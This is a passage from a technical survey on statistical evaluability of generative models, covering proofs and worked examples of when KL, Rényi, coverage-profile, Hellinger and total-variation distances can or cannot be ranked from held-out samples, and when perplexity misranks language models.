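A rough calculation shows where the constant comes from. Suppose the network has a million weights, and that rounding each weight to one of 1,000 values hardly changes its output. The infinite class then reduces to 10^3,000,000 networks. The union bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, about 7 million, so an error of 0.1 takes about 350 million draws. The number of draws grows with the number of weights and depends on the dimension of the images only through the size of the network.

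The same bound shows that a model can come close to the truth in this distance by memorising samples. If 350 million draws from the true distribution come within about 0.1 of it on every network in the class, so does a model that produces only those draws. The distance also misses any difference that no network in the class can detect. Bottou and colleagues warn that constraining the tests too severely may make meaningfully different distributions look the same, and can change the meaning of the criterion. A neural-network distance near zero therefore doesn't show that W1 is small.

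An evaluator can make up for some of this by adding tests. In the May paper, Aiyer and colleagues prove that combining classes that have uniform convergence gives a class that also has it. The combination can be, for example, the average or the maximum of one test from each class. So an evaluator can combine the length tests with a class of networks and still estimate the resulting IPM.

As with TV, 10,000 held-out draws are enough to certify a lower limit on the distance. The evaluator trains a network on half the draws to separate them from the model's outputs, then measures the difference between the network's average on the other half and its average on the model's outputs. If the network takes values from 0 to 1, the sampling error is at most about 0.019. If the network is also 1-Lipschitz, the difference minus this error is a lower limit on W1.

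## Proofs that KL and Rényi divergences cannot be ranked from a sample

If every test takes values from 0 to 1, an output with probability one in a million can change an IPM by at most about a millionth. KL divergence has no such limit because it depends on the ratio q*(x)/q(x) at each output, which can be arbitrarily large. A single output that the sample almost certainly misses can therefore determine the whole value.

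The Rényi divergences are a family of such measures, with an order α that sets how heavily large ratios count. For any α above 1,

D_α(q* ‖ q) = 1/(α − 1) × log( average, over outputs x drawn from q*, of (q*(x)/q(x))^(α − 1) ).

The Rényi divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1. It never decreases as α increases, and it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity, as Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) note in *Estimation of KL Divergence*. The table shows the values for the three-output example from the first section, where the true probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and model A gives the last output a probability of only 0.01.

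| | KL | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.152 | 0.605 | 2.303 |
| Model B | 0.046 | 0.088 | 0.288 |

### Two models that swap two rare outputs

Aiyer and colleagues prove that no Rényi divergence of order above 1 is even weakly evaluable, using a counterexample with only three possible outputs. Two models give a common output the same probability and swap the probabilities of two rare ones. The following numbers are an example for order 2.

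| | Common output | Rare output a | Rare output b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | almost 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Model 2 | almost 1 | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose the true distribution is model 1, so model 1's divergence is 0. For model 2, the ratio at output a is e⁴⁰. Output a has true probability e⁻²⁰, so it adds e²⁰ (about 485 million) to the average ratio. The logarithm of that average is 20, so model 2's divergence is 20. If the true distribution is model 2 instead, the two divergences are swapped.

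A sample of 10,000 draws has only about a 0.002% chance of containing a rare output. Without one, the evaluator can only guess which model is correct, as with the rare, very long texts in the proof about unbounded tests.

No factor c helps either, because the correct model's divergence is 0, and c times 0 is 0. For larger samples, we can make the rare outputs rarer and the ratio between their probabilities larger. The total variation (TV) distance between the two models is only two billionths, so the same mistake would be harmless under TV.

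The same construction works for KL, but it needs a far larger ratio because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio. With the numbers in the table, the KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.00000008. If instead the rare outputs have probability one in a million under one model, and the other model's probability is smaller by a factor of e^2,000,000, the KL divergence of the wrong model is a millionth of two million, or 2. A sample of 10,000 draws misses both rare outputs 99% of the time, so for at least one true distribution the algorithm picks the wrong model at least 49.5% of the time.

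A log-ratio of two million is possible when an output is a whole document. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a particular file of 185,000 tokens a log-probability of about −2 million. If one document in a million were a copy of that file, the log-ratio would be about as large as the proof needs. But few serious models are that bad, and a KL gap of 2 may be small for long documents, because the KL divergence over whole sequences generally grows with their length (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *The Coverage Principle*). The proof can make the gap arbitrarily large, but only with ever more extreme ratios. An evaluator who ranks models by KL assumes that such ratios do not occur.

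The proof needs two rare outputs. If the models differed on only one, which model 1 produces once in a million draws and model 2 practically never, the evaluator could pick model 1 without looking at any data. Even if model 2 were the truth, model 1's KL divergence would be about a millionth, because model 1 would give only a little probability to an output that practically never occurs. When the models' probabilities for two outputs are swapped, neither choice is safe, because each model gives almost no probability to an output that the other occasionally produces.

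A developer who can release a blend of the two models avoids this problem. An equal blend gives every output at least half the probability that either model gives it, so its KL divergence exceeds the better model's by at most log 2, or about 0.69. This bound holds for any true distribution and requires no held-out data. In the example, the blend's divergence is less than a millionth.

An evaluator who has only samples from the model can fail to estimate KL divergence even when there are just two possible outputs. In an example from Bu and colleagues, the true distribution is a fair coin, and the model gives heads a probability of either 5 × 10⁻⁷ or e^(−1,000,000). The KL divergence is about 6.6 in the first case and 500,000 in the second, yet in both cases 10,000 draws from the model are all tails at least 99.5% of the time. The evaluator could easily estimate the TV distance between two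 coins from the same number of draws.

*Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently reaches the same impossibility result. Both works also show that KL can be estimated from samples if the ratio q*(x)/q(x) has a known cap. With k possible outputs and a cap of f, the evaluator needs on the order of k/log k draws from the true distribution and f times as many from the model. For a million outputs and a cap of 10, that is about 72,000 and 720,000 draws, ignoring constant factors. A model whose probabilities have a floor always has such a cap. For other models, the cap is an assumption that can't be confirmed from the sample.

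### What a sample can certify about KL

Even when a model is far from the truth, a finite sample limits how large a KL divergence an evaluator can prove. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any procedure that takes a known distribution p and n draws from an unknown distribution r, and reports a lower bound on KL(p ‖ r). The bound must be valid with probability at least 1 − δ for every p and r. They prove that, for any n of at least 2 and any r, the reported bound is at most log n with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

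With 10,000 draws, log n is about 9.2. A procedure that gives a valid lower bound on the divergence 99% of the time therefore gives a bound of at most 9.2 at least 96% of the time, even if the true divergence is in the thousands. It would need about 10⁴³ draws to regularly give a lower bound of 100.

The proof replaces r with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/n and from r otherwise. The mixture gives every output at least 1/n of the probability that p gives it, so the KL divergence from p to the mixture is at most log n. A valid procedure must therefore return at most log n on samples from the mixture, except with probability δ. At least a quarter of these samples contain no draws from p, and those are distributed exactly like samples from r. Even if all the procedure's errors fall in that quarter, it returns more than log n on samples from r with probability at most 4δ.

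An evaluator knows the model and samples the truth, so this theorem applies to KL(q ‖ q*), the reverse of the divergence behind log loss. The reverse divergence is large when the model produces outputs that the truth almost never does. In the usual direction, KL(q* ‖ q), an evaluator who knows the model's probabilities can sometimes certify a value much larger than log n. Suppose a model writes in French with probability e^(−1,000), and 9,000 of 10,000 held-out texts are French. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true share of French above 0.887 with 95% confidence, so the KL divergence is at least about 887. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) extends the log n limit to evaluators who have only n samples from the model and n from the truth, so they can't certify such a large value.

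An evaluator can't get a useful upper bound on KL(q* ‖ q), even if they know the model q. The natural approach is to subtract a lower bound on the entropy of q* from the cross-entropy. McAllester and Stratos also show a limit on how high that lower bound can be, for any procedure that uses only how many outputs appear once, twice and so on. With 10,000 draws, a lower bound that is valid 95% of the time is at most about 22 in roughly 90% of samples, however large the true entropy is. In those samples, if a model's log loss is 500 per document, the upper bound on its KL is at least about 478, even if the model is perfect.

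Other methods also fail if the model gives some outputs arbitrarily small probabilities, because the true distribution might produce one of these outputs too rarely for it to appear in the sample.

### Counting large ratios instead of averaging them

One possible repair is to cap what a single output can contribute. The coverage profile, which Chen and colleagues introduced, counts how often the model gives an output at most 1/N of its true probability:

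coverage profile at N = probability, for x drawn from q*, that q*(x)/q(x) ≥ N.

A lower coverage profile is better. The definition comes from Best-of-N, a way of using language models in which a program draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model gives the good answers less than 1/N of their probability under the true distribution, N draws will probably miss them. Chen and colleagues prove that how much success Best-of-N loses in this way matches the coverage profile up to constant factors. A small KL guarantees good coverage, because the profile at N is at most KL / log(N/e). With a KL of 2 and N = 1,000, at most 34% of real outputs can be underweighted by a factor of 1,000 or more.

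The coverage profile removes the problem with rare outputs, because an output with probability two in a billion adds at most two billionths, however badly the model underweights it. But Aiyer and colleagues show that the sharp threshold at N creates another problem, even with only two possible outputs, for example when N = 2.

| | Output a | Output b | Coverage profile under truth 1 | Coverage profile under truth 2 |
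|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | | |
| Truth 2 | 0.9899 | 0.0101 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

Under truth 1, the true probability of output a is exactly 2 times the probability model 1 gives it, so a counts in full. Under truth 2, it is 1.9998 times that probability, so a does not count at all. The evaluator therefore has to pick model 2 under truth 1 and model 1 under truth 2. But 10,000 draws contain about 100 copies of b under truth 1 and 101 under truth 2, with a typical fluctuation of 10, so the evaluator can hardly tell the two truths apart from the sample. Any algorithm picks the wrong model at least 48% of the time under one of the two truths.

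With these numbers, an evaluator who tolerates an additive error of 0.005 can't guarantee any factor up to 98. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller probability rules out larger factors, so the coverage profile is not weakly evaluable. Every possible output in this example has a true probability of at least 0.01, so outputs too rare to appear in the sample don't cause the failure.

Aiyer and colleagues restore exact ranking with two assumptions. Every output that the truth can produce has probability at least γ, and for both models every ratio q*(x)/q(x) stays at least α away from N. The evaluator counts how often each output occurs, uses these frequencies in place of q*, and picks the model with the lower coverage profile. The number of draws that suffices is the larger of

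3(N + α)² / (α²γ) × log(4/(γδ)) and (2/ε²) × log(8/δ).

The first expression makes each frequency accurate enough to put the ratio on the correct side of N. The second makes the total probability of the underweighted outputs accurate. With N = 2, α = 0.5, γ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the first expression gives about 67,000 draws, and an error of 0.05 does not increase this number. If the true distribution is uniform on a trillion outputs, γ is 10⁻¹² and the formula gives about 2.4 quadrillion draws. The theorem is therefore useful for data such as diagnostic codes but not for text. The evaluator also cannot check the margin α without already knowing q* fairly well.

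Chen and colleagues need no lower bound on the true probabilities. They run a tournament in which each model's rivals stand in for the unknown true distribution. For each model and rival, the evaluator computes the share of held-out items to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the model does. The winner is the model whose largest share against any rival is smallest.

The guarantee holds the winner and the best candidate to different thresholds. With N = 10,000, for example, the share of real outputs that the winner underweights a millionfold is at most a constant times the sum of three terms. These are the share that the best candidate underweights a hundredfold, a fixed 0.01, and a sampling error that shrinks as 1/n. The gap between the thresholds avoids the impossibility proof. In the two-output example, neither model underweights any output threefold under either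 truth, so both choices are acceptable at a looser threshold.

The fixed 0.01 doesn't shrink with more data. A second tournament removes it by also using outputs that the candidates generate, but it assumes that some candidate's probability for every possible output is within a known factor of the true probability. The proof rules out ranking models by the coverage profile at a single N, and neither tournament does this. A developer choosing a checkpoint for Best-of-N may well care little about the difference.

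### Leaving out a small fraction of outputs

Another fix keeps the logarithms but ignores the outputs whose probability the model most underestimates. The β-restricted KL divergence of Aiyer and colleagues is the smallest average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over any set of outputs with true probability at least 1 − β, or zero if that average is negative. With β = 0.1, a model can give zero probability to a tenth of real outputs without penalty.

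Aiyer and colleagues prove that this metric is not strongly evaluable, using a hidden half like the one that makes TV impossible to measure. In one version, β = 0.1 and both models spread their probability evenly over a trillion ordinary outputs.

| | Ordinary outputs together | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Model 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |

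The true distribution spreads probability 0.90 evenly over either all the ordinary outputs or a hidden half of them. If it covers them all, model 1's restricted KL is 0, because the set can leave out output a, and model 2's is 0.040. If it covers half, model 1's restricted KL is log 2, or 0.693, and model 2's is 0.656, so the ranking reverses. A sample of 10,000 draws can distinguish the two cases only if an ordinary output repeats, which happens in fewer than one sample in 10,000. A rough ranking may still be possible, since an evaluator who always picked model 1 would get a restricted KL at most 1.06 times the smaller of the two.

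Aiyer and colleagues leave open whether the metric is weakly evaluable, but a variation on the coverage example seems to show that it is not. Let β = 0.05, and suppose there are only two outputs, the second with a true probability of either 0.05 or 0.050001. Model 1 gives the second output a probability of e^(−1,000), and model 2 gives it 0.70. If the true probability is 0.05, the set can leave out the second output, so model 1's value is 0 and model 2's is 0.96. If it is 0.050001, the set must include the second output, so model 1's value jumps to about 50, while model 2's stays at 0.96.

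No realistic sample distinguishes 0.05 from 0.050001. Making model 1's tiny probability even smaller raises the 50 without limit, so no factor c is enough. Letting the set leave out part of an output wouldn't help, because the leftover millionth would still count and its log-ratio could be many millions. Trimming removes a fixed share of the truth, and the log-ratio just beyond that share is still unbounded.

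### The Hellinger distance

TV allows a rough ranking because of two properties that these divergences lack. First, if two possible true distributions are so close that samples can't distinguish them, a model's TV is nearly the same under both, so choosing the wrong model increases TV only slightly. A model's KL can change from 0 to 2 between two such distributions, and its coverage profile from 0.99 to 0. Second, TV satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL doesn't. This keeps the chosen model's TV within a factor of 3 of the best model's even when the possible true distributions are far apart but still indistinguishable, like the uniform distributions on a trillion outputs and on a hidden half of them.

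The Hellinger distance H has both properties, although like KL it compares probabilities output by output:

H² = ½ × the sum, over outputs, of (√q(x) − √q*(x))².

The squared Hellinger distance H² lies between 0 and 1, and is at least TV²/2 and at most TV. Suresh (2020), in *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance*, cites the result that the best test for telling two known distributions apart with error probability δ needs on the order of log(1/δ)/H² draws. In the KL construction, H² between the two models is about a millionth, so distinguishing them takes on the order of a million draws.

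Suresh gives a simple way to rank two models by Hellinger distance. For each held-out item, the evaluator computes

( q₁(x) − q₂(x) ) / ( q₁(x) + q₂(x) ),

and picks model 1 if the average is positive. If model 1 gives an item three times as much probability as model 2 does, the item contributes 0.5. If the factor is a trillion, the item contributes almost exactly 1, so no single item can dominate. Suresh proves that this finds the closer model whenever the other is more than about 3.41 times as far from the truth. He also shows that comparing likelihoods, as perplexity does, has no such guarantee for any factor.

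A test that Yannick Baraud published in 2011 does better. As Modak, Balakrishnan and Suresh (2025) present it in *On Robust Hypothesis Testing with respect to the Hellinger Distance*, each held-out item contributes √(q₁(x)/u(x)) − √(q₂(x)/u(x)), where u is the equal blend of the two models. The evaluator adds a correction that depends only on the models. On average, the result is at least

0.59 × H²(truth, model 2) − 3.41 × H²(truth, model 1),

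which is positive whenever model 2's squared distance is more than 5.83 times model 1's. Each item's contribution is at most √2 in size, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for every truth and every pair of models. In unsquared terms, the Hellinger distance is weakly evaluable with a factor of √5.83, or about 2.41.

This gives an upper bound on the best factor, which Aiyer and colleagues had called unclear. Their lower bound of about 1.12 is also well below the best known, from Modak and colleagues, who prove that no method, even a randomized one, can guarantee a factor below about 1.85. In their construction, the models have no outputs in common. For example, model 1 might draw evenly from one library of a trillion texts and model 2 from another. Half of the real texts come evenly from the whole of one library, and the other half from a hidden thousandth of the other.

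If the truth covers the whole of model 1's library, model 1 is at Hellinger distance 0.54 and model 2 at 0.99, a ratio of 1.83. If it covers the whole of model 2's library instead, the distances swap. Either way, half the held-out texts come from each library, so only repeated texts could distinguish the two cases. The chance of a repeat in 10,000 draws is about 1.2%. A smaller hidden part in larger libraries brings the ratio closer to 1.85.

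The best factor for the Hellinger distance therefore lies between 1.85 and 2.41, a range that the dichotomy of Aiyer and colleagues rules out for bounded IPMs. Modak and colleagues show that the best factor is 1.85 for two models with no outputs in common. The evaluator achieves it by picking the model whose possible outputs include more of the held-out items. They suspect that the best factor for models in general is higher, because for TV it is 2 for models with no outputs in common and 3 in general.

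## Proofs about when perplexity misranks models and when it does not

Developers usually rank language models by log loss, or by perplexity, which gives the same order. With enough data, this order normally matches the order by KL divergence, but it can be the reverse of the order by total variation (TV). In the example below, the log loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is the value that a very large held-out sample would give.

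| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | TV from the truth | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Model B | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.199 | 1.38 |

Model A has the lower log loss, although 40% of its outputs are impossible and its TV is twice model B's. Larger samples make this misranking more likely. A has the lower log loss whenever output 2 makes up more than 14.7% of the sample, which happens in about 92% of samples of 100 draws and in practically every sample of 10,000.

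The Scheffé test picks B from the same data. A gives outputs 2 and 3 more probability than B does, a total of 0.6 against 0.001, and their true share of 0.2 is closer to 0.001.

### Impossible outputs cost little

Output 3 never appears in the held-out sample, so it affects A's log loss only by taking probability away from output 1. This halves the probability A gives to output 1, which makes up 80% of the real outputs, and so raises A's log loss by 0.8 × log 2, or 0.55 nats.

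*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an extreme case, a model that samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. This mixture gives every output at least a hundredth of the probability the good model does, so its log loss is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, higher per output. The log-probabilities of different models can differ by thousands of nats on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so the mixture can still score better than any model that the good model beats by more than 4.61 nats.

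The differences between models are smaller for short texts, but 4.61 nats can still be small by comparison. Gao and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 on lines of Wikipedia text. The largest version's log-probability was 12.4 to 13.4 nats per line higher than that of GPT-2 Large, the next largest. So a program that ran the largest version 1% of the time and printed random characters otherwise would still beat GPT-2 Large by more than 7 nats per line, even though its TV from the truth would be at least about 0.99.

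Theis and colleagues also defend the log loss against this kind of example, because a model that mostly produces noise may still be useful when it has something to condition on. Suppose the good component gives each token of a real prompt a probability of about e^(−3), and the noise component picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. After two tokens, the odds that the text came from the noise component drop from 99 to 1 down to about 4 in a million. The mixture then continues the prompt almost exactly as the good component would. A developer of a chat assistant might therefore accept the log loss's ranking, but a hospital that wants to generate synthetic records without a prompt should not.

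### One underweighted output can dominate

Nearly all of model B's log loss comes from output 2, which contributes 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.38 nats. If B gave output 2 a probability of e^(−1,000) instead of 0.001, its log loss would rise to 200 nats, but its TV would rise only from 0.199 to 0.2.

Aiyer and colleagues combine the two effects to prove that log loss cannot rank models by TV within any factor c. The Scheffé test achieves a factor of 3 for TV, so the failure is due to log loss rather than the metric. A version of their construction with c near 200 uses three kinds of document.

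| | Ordinary documents | Contracts | Impossible documents | TV | Log loss above the truth's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.4975 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Model 2 | almost 1 | 0.0025 × e^(−600) | 0 | 0.0025 | 1.50 |

Half of model 1's documents are impossible. Model 2 is perfect except that it practically never writes contracts, which make up one real document in 400. It gives each contract only e^(−600) times the right probability. Model 1 has the lower log loss in more than 99% of samples of 10,000 documents. If a contract has 1,000 tokens, the factor of e^(−600) is an average shortfall of only 0.6 nats per token, which means that model 2 gives each token a little over half the right probability. The same construction works for a larger factor c if the contracts are rarer and the shortfall is larger.

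They prove the same for the β-restricted KL divergence, which lets the evaluator leave out a share β of real outputs. Let β = 0.1, and suppose the true distribution gives two outputs probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Model 1 is far off, giving them 0.045 and 0.955, and its restricted KL is about 2.5. Model 2 always produces the first output, and its restricted KL is 0 because the evaluator may leave out the second. But if the sample contains the second output, model 2's log loss is infinite and perplexity ranks model 1 higher. This happens in 65% of samples of ten draws and in nearly all samples of 100.

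In practice, a few items can dominate a comparison of log-probabilities. Gao and colleagues compared two older image generators, a variational autoencoder and a normalizing flow, with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. The flow has a much better FID than the autoencoder (83 against 176, where lower is better) but a much worse log-probability. The autoencoder is about 8,500 nats per image behind the diffusion model, and the flow is about 133,000 behind, with a confidence interval from 118,000 to 148,000. If they used the standard 10,000 test images, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 900,000 nats per image, nearly seven times the average gap. A standard deviation that large would arise if about 2% of the images accounted for the entire gap.

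### When one model is almost exact

The log loss does approximately rank models by TV if one of them nearly matches the truth everywhere. Aiyer and colleagues assume that one of two candidates gives every output between 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ times its true probability, where Δ is at most of order ε². They prove that with a sample of order log(1/δ)/ε², the model with the lower log loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most ε farther from the truth in TV than the other.

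The proof compares both models' log loss with that of the true distribution. The evaluator can't compute the true distribution's log loss, but the proof only requires that it exist. The nearly exact model gives each held-out item at least 1 − Δ times its true probability, so its log loss exceeds the true distribution's by at most −log(1 − Δ), or about Δ for small Δ. The remaining step is to show that a model far from the true distribution almost never has a log loss this low.

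Let q be such a model. For one draw x from the truth, the average of √(q(x)/q*(x)) is the sum over all outputs of √(q(x)·q*(x)), which equals 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance. The draws are independent, so the product of these square roots over n draws has an average of (1 − H²)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nH²). If q's log loss is within Δ of the truth's, the product is at least e^(−nΔ/2). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. So

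probability that q's log loss is within Δ of the truth's ≤ e^(nΔ/2 − nH²) ≤ e^(−n(ε² − Δ)/2).

The last step uses H² ≥ TV²/2 and the assumption that q's TV is at least ε. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.005, about 1,200 draws reduce this probability to 5%.

The sample size is modest, but the condition on the candidate is strict. Δ = 0.005 means that for a document of 1,000 tokens, the errors in log-probability must add up to no more than 0.005 nats, an average of five millionths of a nat per token. Copies of the same language model may not be that close to each other. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) reports the log-probabilities that 1,018 models gave to 10,000 chunks of text, averaging 972 bytes. The nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B, judging by its name, is probably a re-upload of the same weights, yet the difference between the two models' log-probabilities has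 a standard deviation of about 0.08 nats per chunk. For the next nearest, a fine-tuned version, the standard deviation is 3.7 nats.

Accepting a larger error doesn't help much. Even for ε = 0.5, a sharper form of the same argument requires the better model's log loss on whole documents to be within about 0.29 nats of the truth's. The two largest GPT-2 models differ by more than 40 times that on a single line. The condition is plausible for data with few possible values, such as diagnostic codes, or when the "truth" is a language model and the candidate is a lightly compressed copy of it, but it does not seem plausible for human text. For the restricted KL, Aiyer and colleagues know of no comparable condition except the assumption that one candidate is the truth.

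### A floor under the probabilities

So far the target has been TV. For KL, log loss is the natural score, but no single sample size works for every true distribution and every pair of models. The proof of this relies on a model that gives some real document a probability e^(2,000,000) times too small. The evaluator knows the candidates' probabilities and can exclude such models. The short derivation below uses Hoeffding's inequality and does not appear in either paper by Aiyer and colleagues.

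The floor comes from a device called prediction smoothing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used it to bound how well a language model does on unseen text, given its loss on the training data. At each step, they mix the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V,

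where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. No token's probability can then fall below α/V. In principle every language model already has a floor, because it can receive only finitely many inputs. But the guaranteed floor shrinks so fast as layers are added that Lotfi and colleagues consider it useless for large models. Work from 2026 still uses the same smoothing, for example *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026).

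With α = 0.01 and V = 100,000, the floor is one in ten million, so no token costs more than log(10⁷) = 16.1 nats. Suppose every document has T tokens, and define the test

f(x) = (1/T) × log( q₁(x) / q₂(x) ).

This test never leaves the range from −16.1 to 16.1. Its average under the truth is exactly the KL divergence of model 2 minus that of model 1, per token, because the truth's entropy cancels. So comparing two smoothed models by KL amounts to measuring one bounded test. Hoeffding's inequality gives

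n = 32.2² × log(40) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 190,000

documents to measure the difference to within 0.1 nats per token at 95% confidence. About 430,000 documents are enough to rank a hundred models at once to the same accuracy.

These sample sizes don't depend on the truth, so KL per token is strongly evaluable among models with this floor. The evaluator can enforce the floor because it constrains only the candidate models, not the truth. The documents must still be independent of the models, because the test changes with each new model.

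The value of each KL is still unknown, because a floor gives no information about the entropy of the true distribution. A smoothed model with a log loss of 500 nats per document has a KL of 0 if it matches the true distribution, and about 472 nats if the true distribution is uniform over a fixed library of a trillion documents that the model once generated.

The floor also does not correct the ranking by TV, and smoothing may even make a model much worse by that measure. Smoothing with α = 0.01 adds at most 0.01 nats per token to the log loss. But when generating text, the smoothed model would draw one token in a hundred from the uniform distribution, so nearly every 1,000-token document would contain random tokens. The evaluator can avoid most of this by choosing a much smaller α, because the range of the test grows only with log(1/α). With α = 10⁻⁶, only one document in a thousand would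 contain a random token, and the required sample would rise from 190,000 to about 470,000.

Mixing once per document requires an even smaller sample in this calculation. If 1% of documents consist entirely of random tokens and the rest come from the model, the loss on a 1,000-token document is at most about 11.52 nats per token, and about 98,000 documents are enough. Lotfi and colleagues found mixing at every token more effective for their purpose, where both the training loss and the range of the loss matter.

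Fixing the length matters because, even with a floor, a rare document of a billion tokens could greatly change the average loss per document, as in the proof about tests with no upper limit. Averaging the loss within each document first avoids this, but gives a short note as much weight as a book. Cutting long documents into equal pieces fixes the length, but pieces of the same document are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues point out that one can draw pieces independently from a fixed collection, but the guarantee then covers only that collection, not the process that produced it.

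### Using the variance instead of the range

Hoeffding's inequality allows f to jump between −16.1 and 16.1 from one document to the next, but real models are far more alike than that. According to *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, the variance of the difference between two models' log-probabilities is about twice the KL divergence between them, if both are close to the truth. For the base model DeepSeek 7B and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the estimated KL is 914 nats per chunk, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 43 nats, or 0.18 nats per token at about four bytes per token.

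Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 nats per token. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, then requires about 820 documents instead of 190,000 for the same accuracy of 0.1, but the evaluator must know the variance. Maurer and Pontil's 2009 version uses the sample variance instead and requires about 3,700 documents. The usual normal approximation would suggest 15, so nearly all of the 3,700 are needed to account for the possibility of rare documents with extreme values.

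These rare documents exist. The map of 1,000 models was built with the lowest 2% of log-probabilities clipped because extremely low values distorted the distances, so the true standard deviations are larger than those above. But even with a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, Bernstein's inequality requires only about 1,500 documents.

The same change helps in the related problem of bounding a model's loss on unseen text from its loss on the training data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced a bound based on the range with one based on the variance. The main term had been log V times the square root of the model's compressed size per training token, and the new bound removed the square root. In their example, the compressed size is about 1/9 nat per token and log V is about 11, so the term falls from about 3.7 nats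 to 1.2.

They also count tokens rather than documents as the sample. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sequences of dependent steps. Applied to held-out data, it would need about 190,000 tokens, or 190 documents of 1,000 tokens, for an accuracy of 0.1 nats. But this only compares the models' expected losses on the next token in the contexts in the sample, and another sample might contain harder contexts. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these expected losses and performance on whole sequences is not fully understood.

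### Confidence intervals for the difference

Evaluators rarely use these worst-case bounds. The interval of Gao and colleagues relies on a normal approximation. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls the interval asymptotically valid, so theory guarantees its coverage (how often it contains the true difference) only in the limit of large samples.

Gao and colleagues checked the intervals' coverage on simulated data. The true distribution was a 10-dimensional Gaussian, one model was identical to it, and the other was slightly shifted and stretched. Over 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 draws each, the 90% intervals contained the true KL difference close to 90% of the time. Intervals from estimating each model's KL separately and subtracting were unreliable, because the entropy of the true distribution no longer cancels exactly. Intervals based on maximum mean discrepancy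 were valid but detected real differences less often.

This is an easy test because a Gaussian has no rare, extreme outputs. For small samples, they use an Edgeworth expansion to correct the interval for the skewness and heavy tails of the differences. On questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they compared the log-probabilities that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B gave to the reference answers. With 50 questions, only the corrected interval excluded zero. With 100 questions, both intervals showed Llama 3 ahead. On the full validation set, its lead was estimated at between 0.14 and 0.22 nats per answer.

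An interval can also show that a difference is too small to matter. The log-probabilities of the largest GPT-2 and a copy of it stored at lower numerical precision differed by less than 0.01 nats per line, and the interval for the difference included zero.

Language model developers often use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *GatedV* (2026), a paper on a modified transformer, describes a typical procedure. It keeps the trained models fixed and records the difference in their total loss on each document. It then draws 2,000 new samples of the documents with replacement and recomputes the difference per token each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling whole documents preserves the dependence between tokens in the same document, and pairing the two models on each document removes the variation that comes from some documents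 being harder than others. The interval doesn't account for the randomness of training, which the paper reports separately as the spread across training runs.

Neither a bootstrap nor an Edgeworth correction can account for a kind of document that the sample does not contain. In 99% of samples in the KL impossibility proof, the estimated difference is exactly zero with an interval of zero width, although the true difference is 2 nats.

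A floor on token probabilities limits how much an interval can miss in this way. A kind of document that makes up 0.03% of real text is absent from about 5% of samples of 10,000 documents. If the floor is one in ten million and all documents have the same length, those documents can change the difference between two models by at most 0.0003 × 16.1, or about 0.005 nats per token. A measured gap of 0.05 nats per token would keep its sign if they were included, but a gap of 0.003 might not.

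## Experiments in which the true distribution is known

With real data, nobody can check whether a score is right, because the true distance is unknown. Experimenters therefore choose the true distribution themselves, give a model a known defect, such as a shifted mean or a missing category, and compute scores from samples of different sizes. They also score a second sample from the true distribution, because even a perfect model rarely scores exactly zero on a finite sample. A score detects the defect if it is clearly worse for the defective model than for this second sample.

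An experiment with a known true distribution covers only one distribution and one model defect at a time, but unlike most of the proofs, it shows how a score behaves at the sample sizes evaluators use.

### A defect in one dimension out of a thousand

Bischoff and colleagues compared three scores that need only samples from the model. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the points onto random lines, measures a Wasserstein distance along each line by sorting the points, and averages the results. The classifier test trains a small neural network to tell the model's outputs from real data. The score is the network's accuracy on samples left out of its training, so 0.5 means the network does no better than chance. The third score is MMD with a Gaussian kernel, whose width the researchers chose separately for each experiment.

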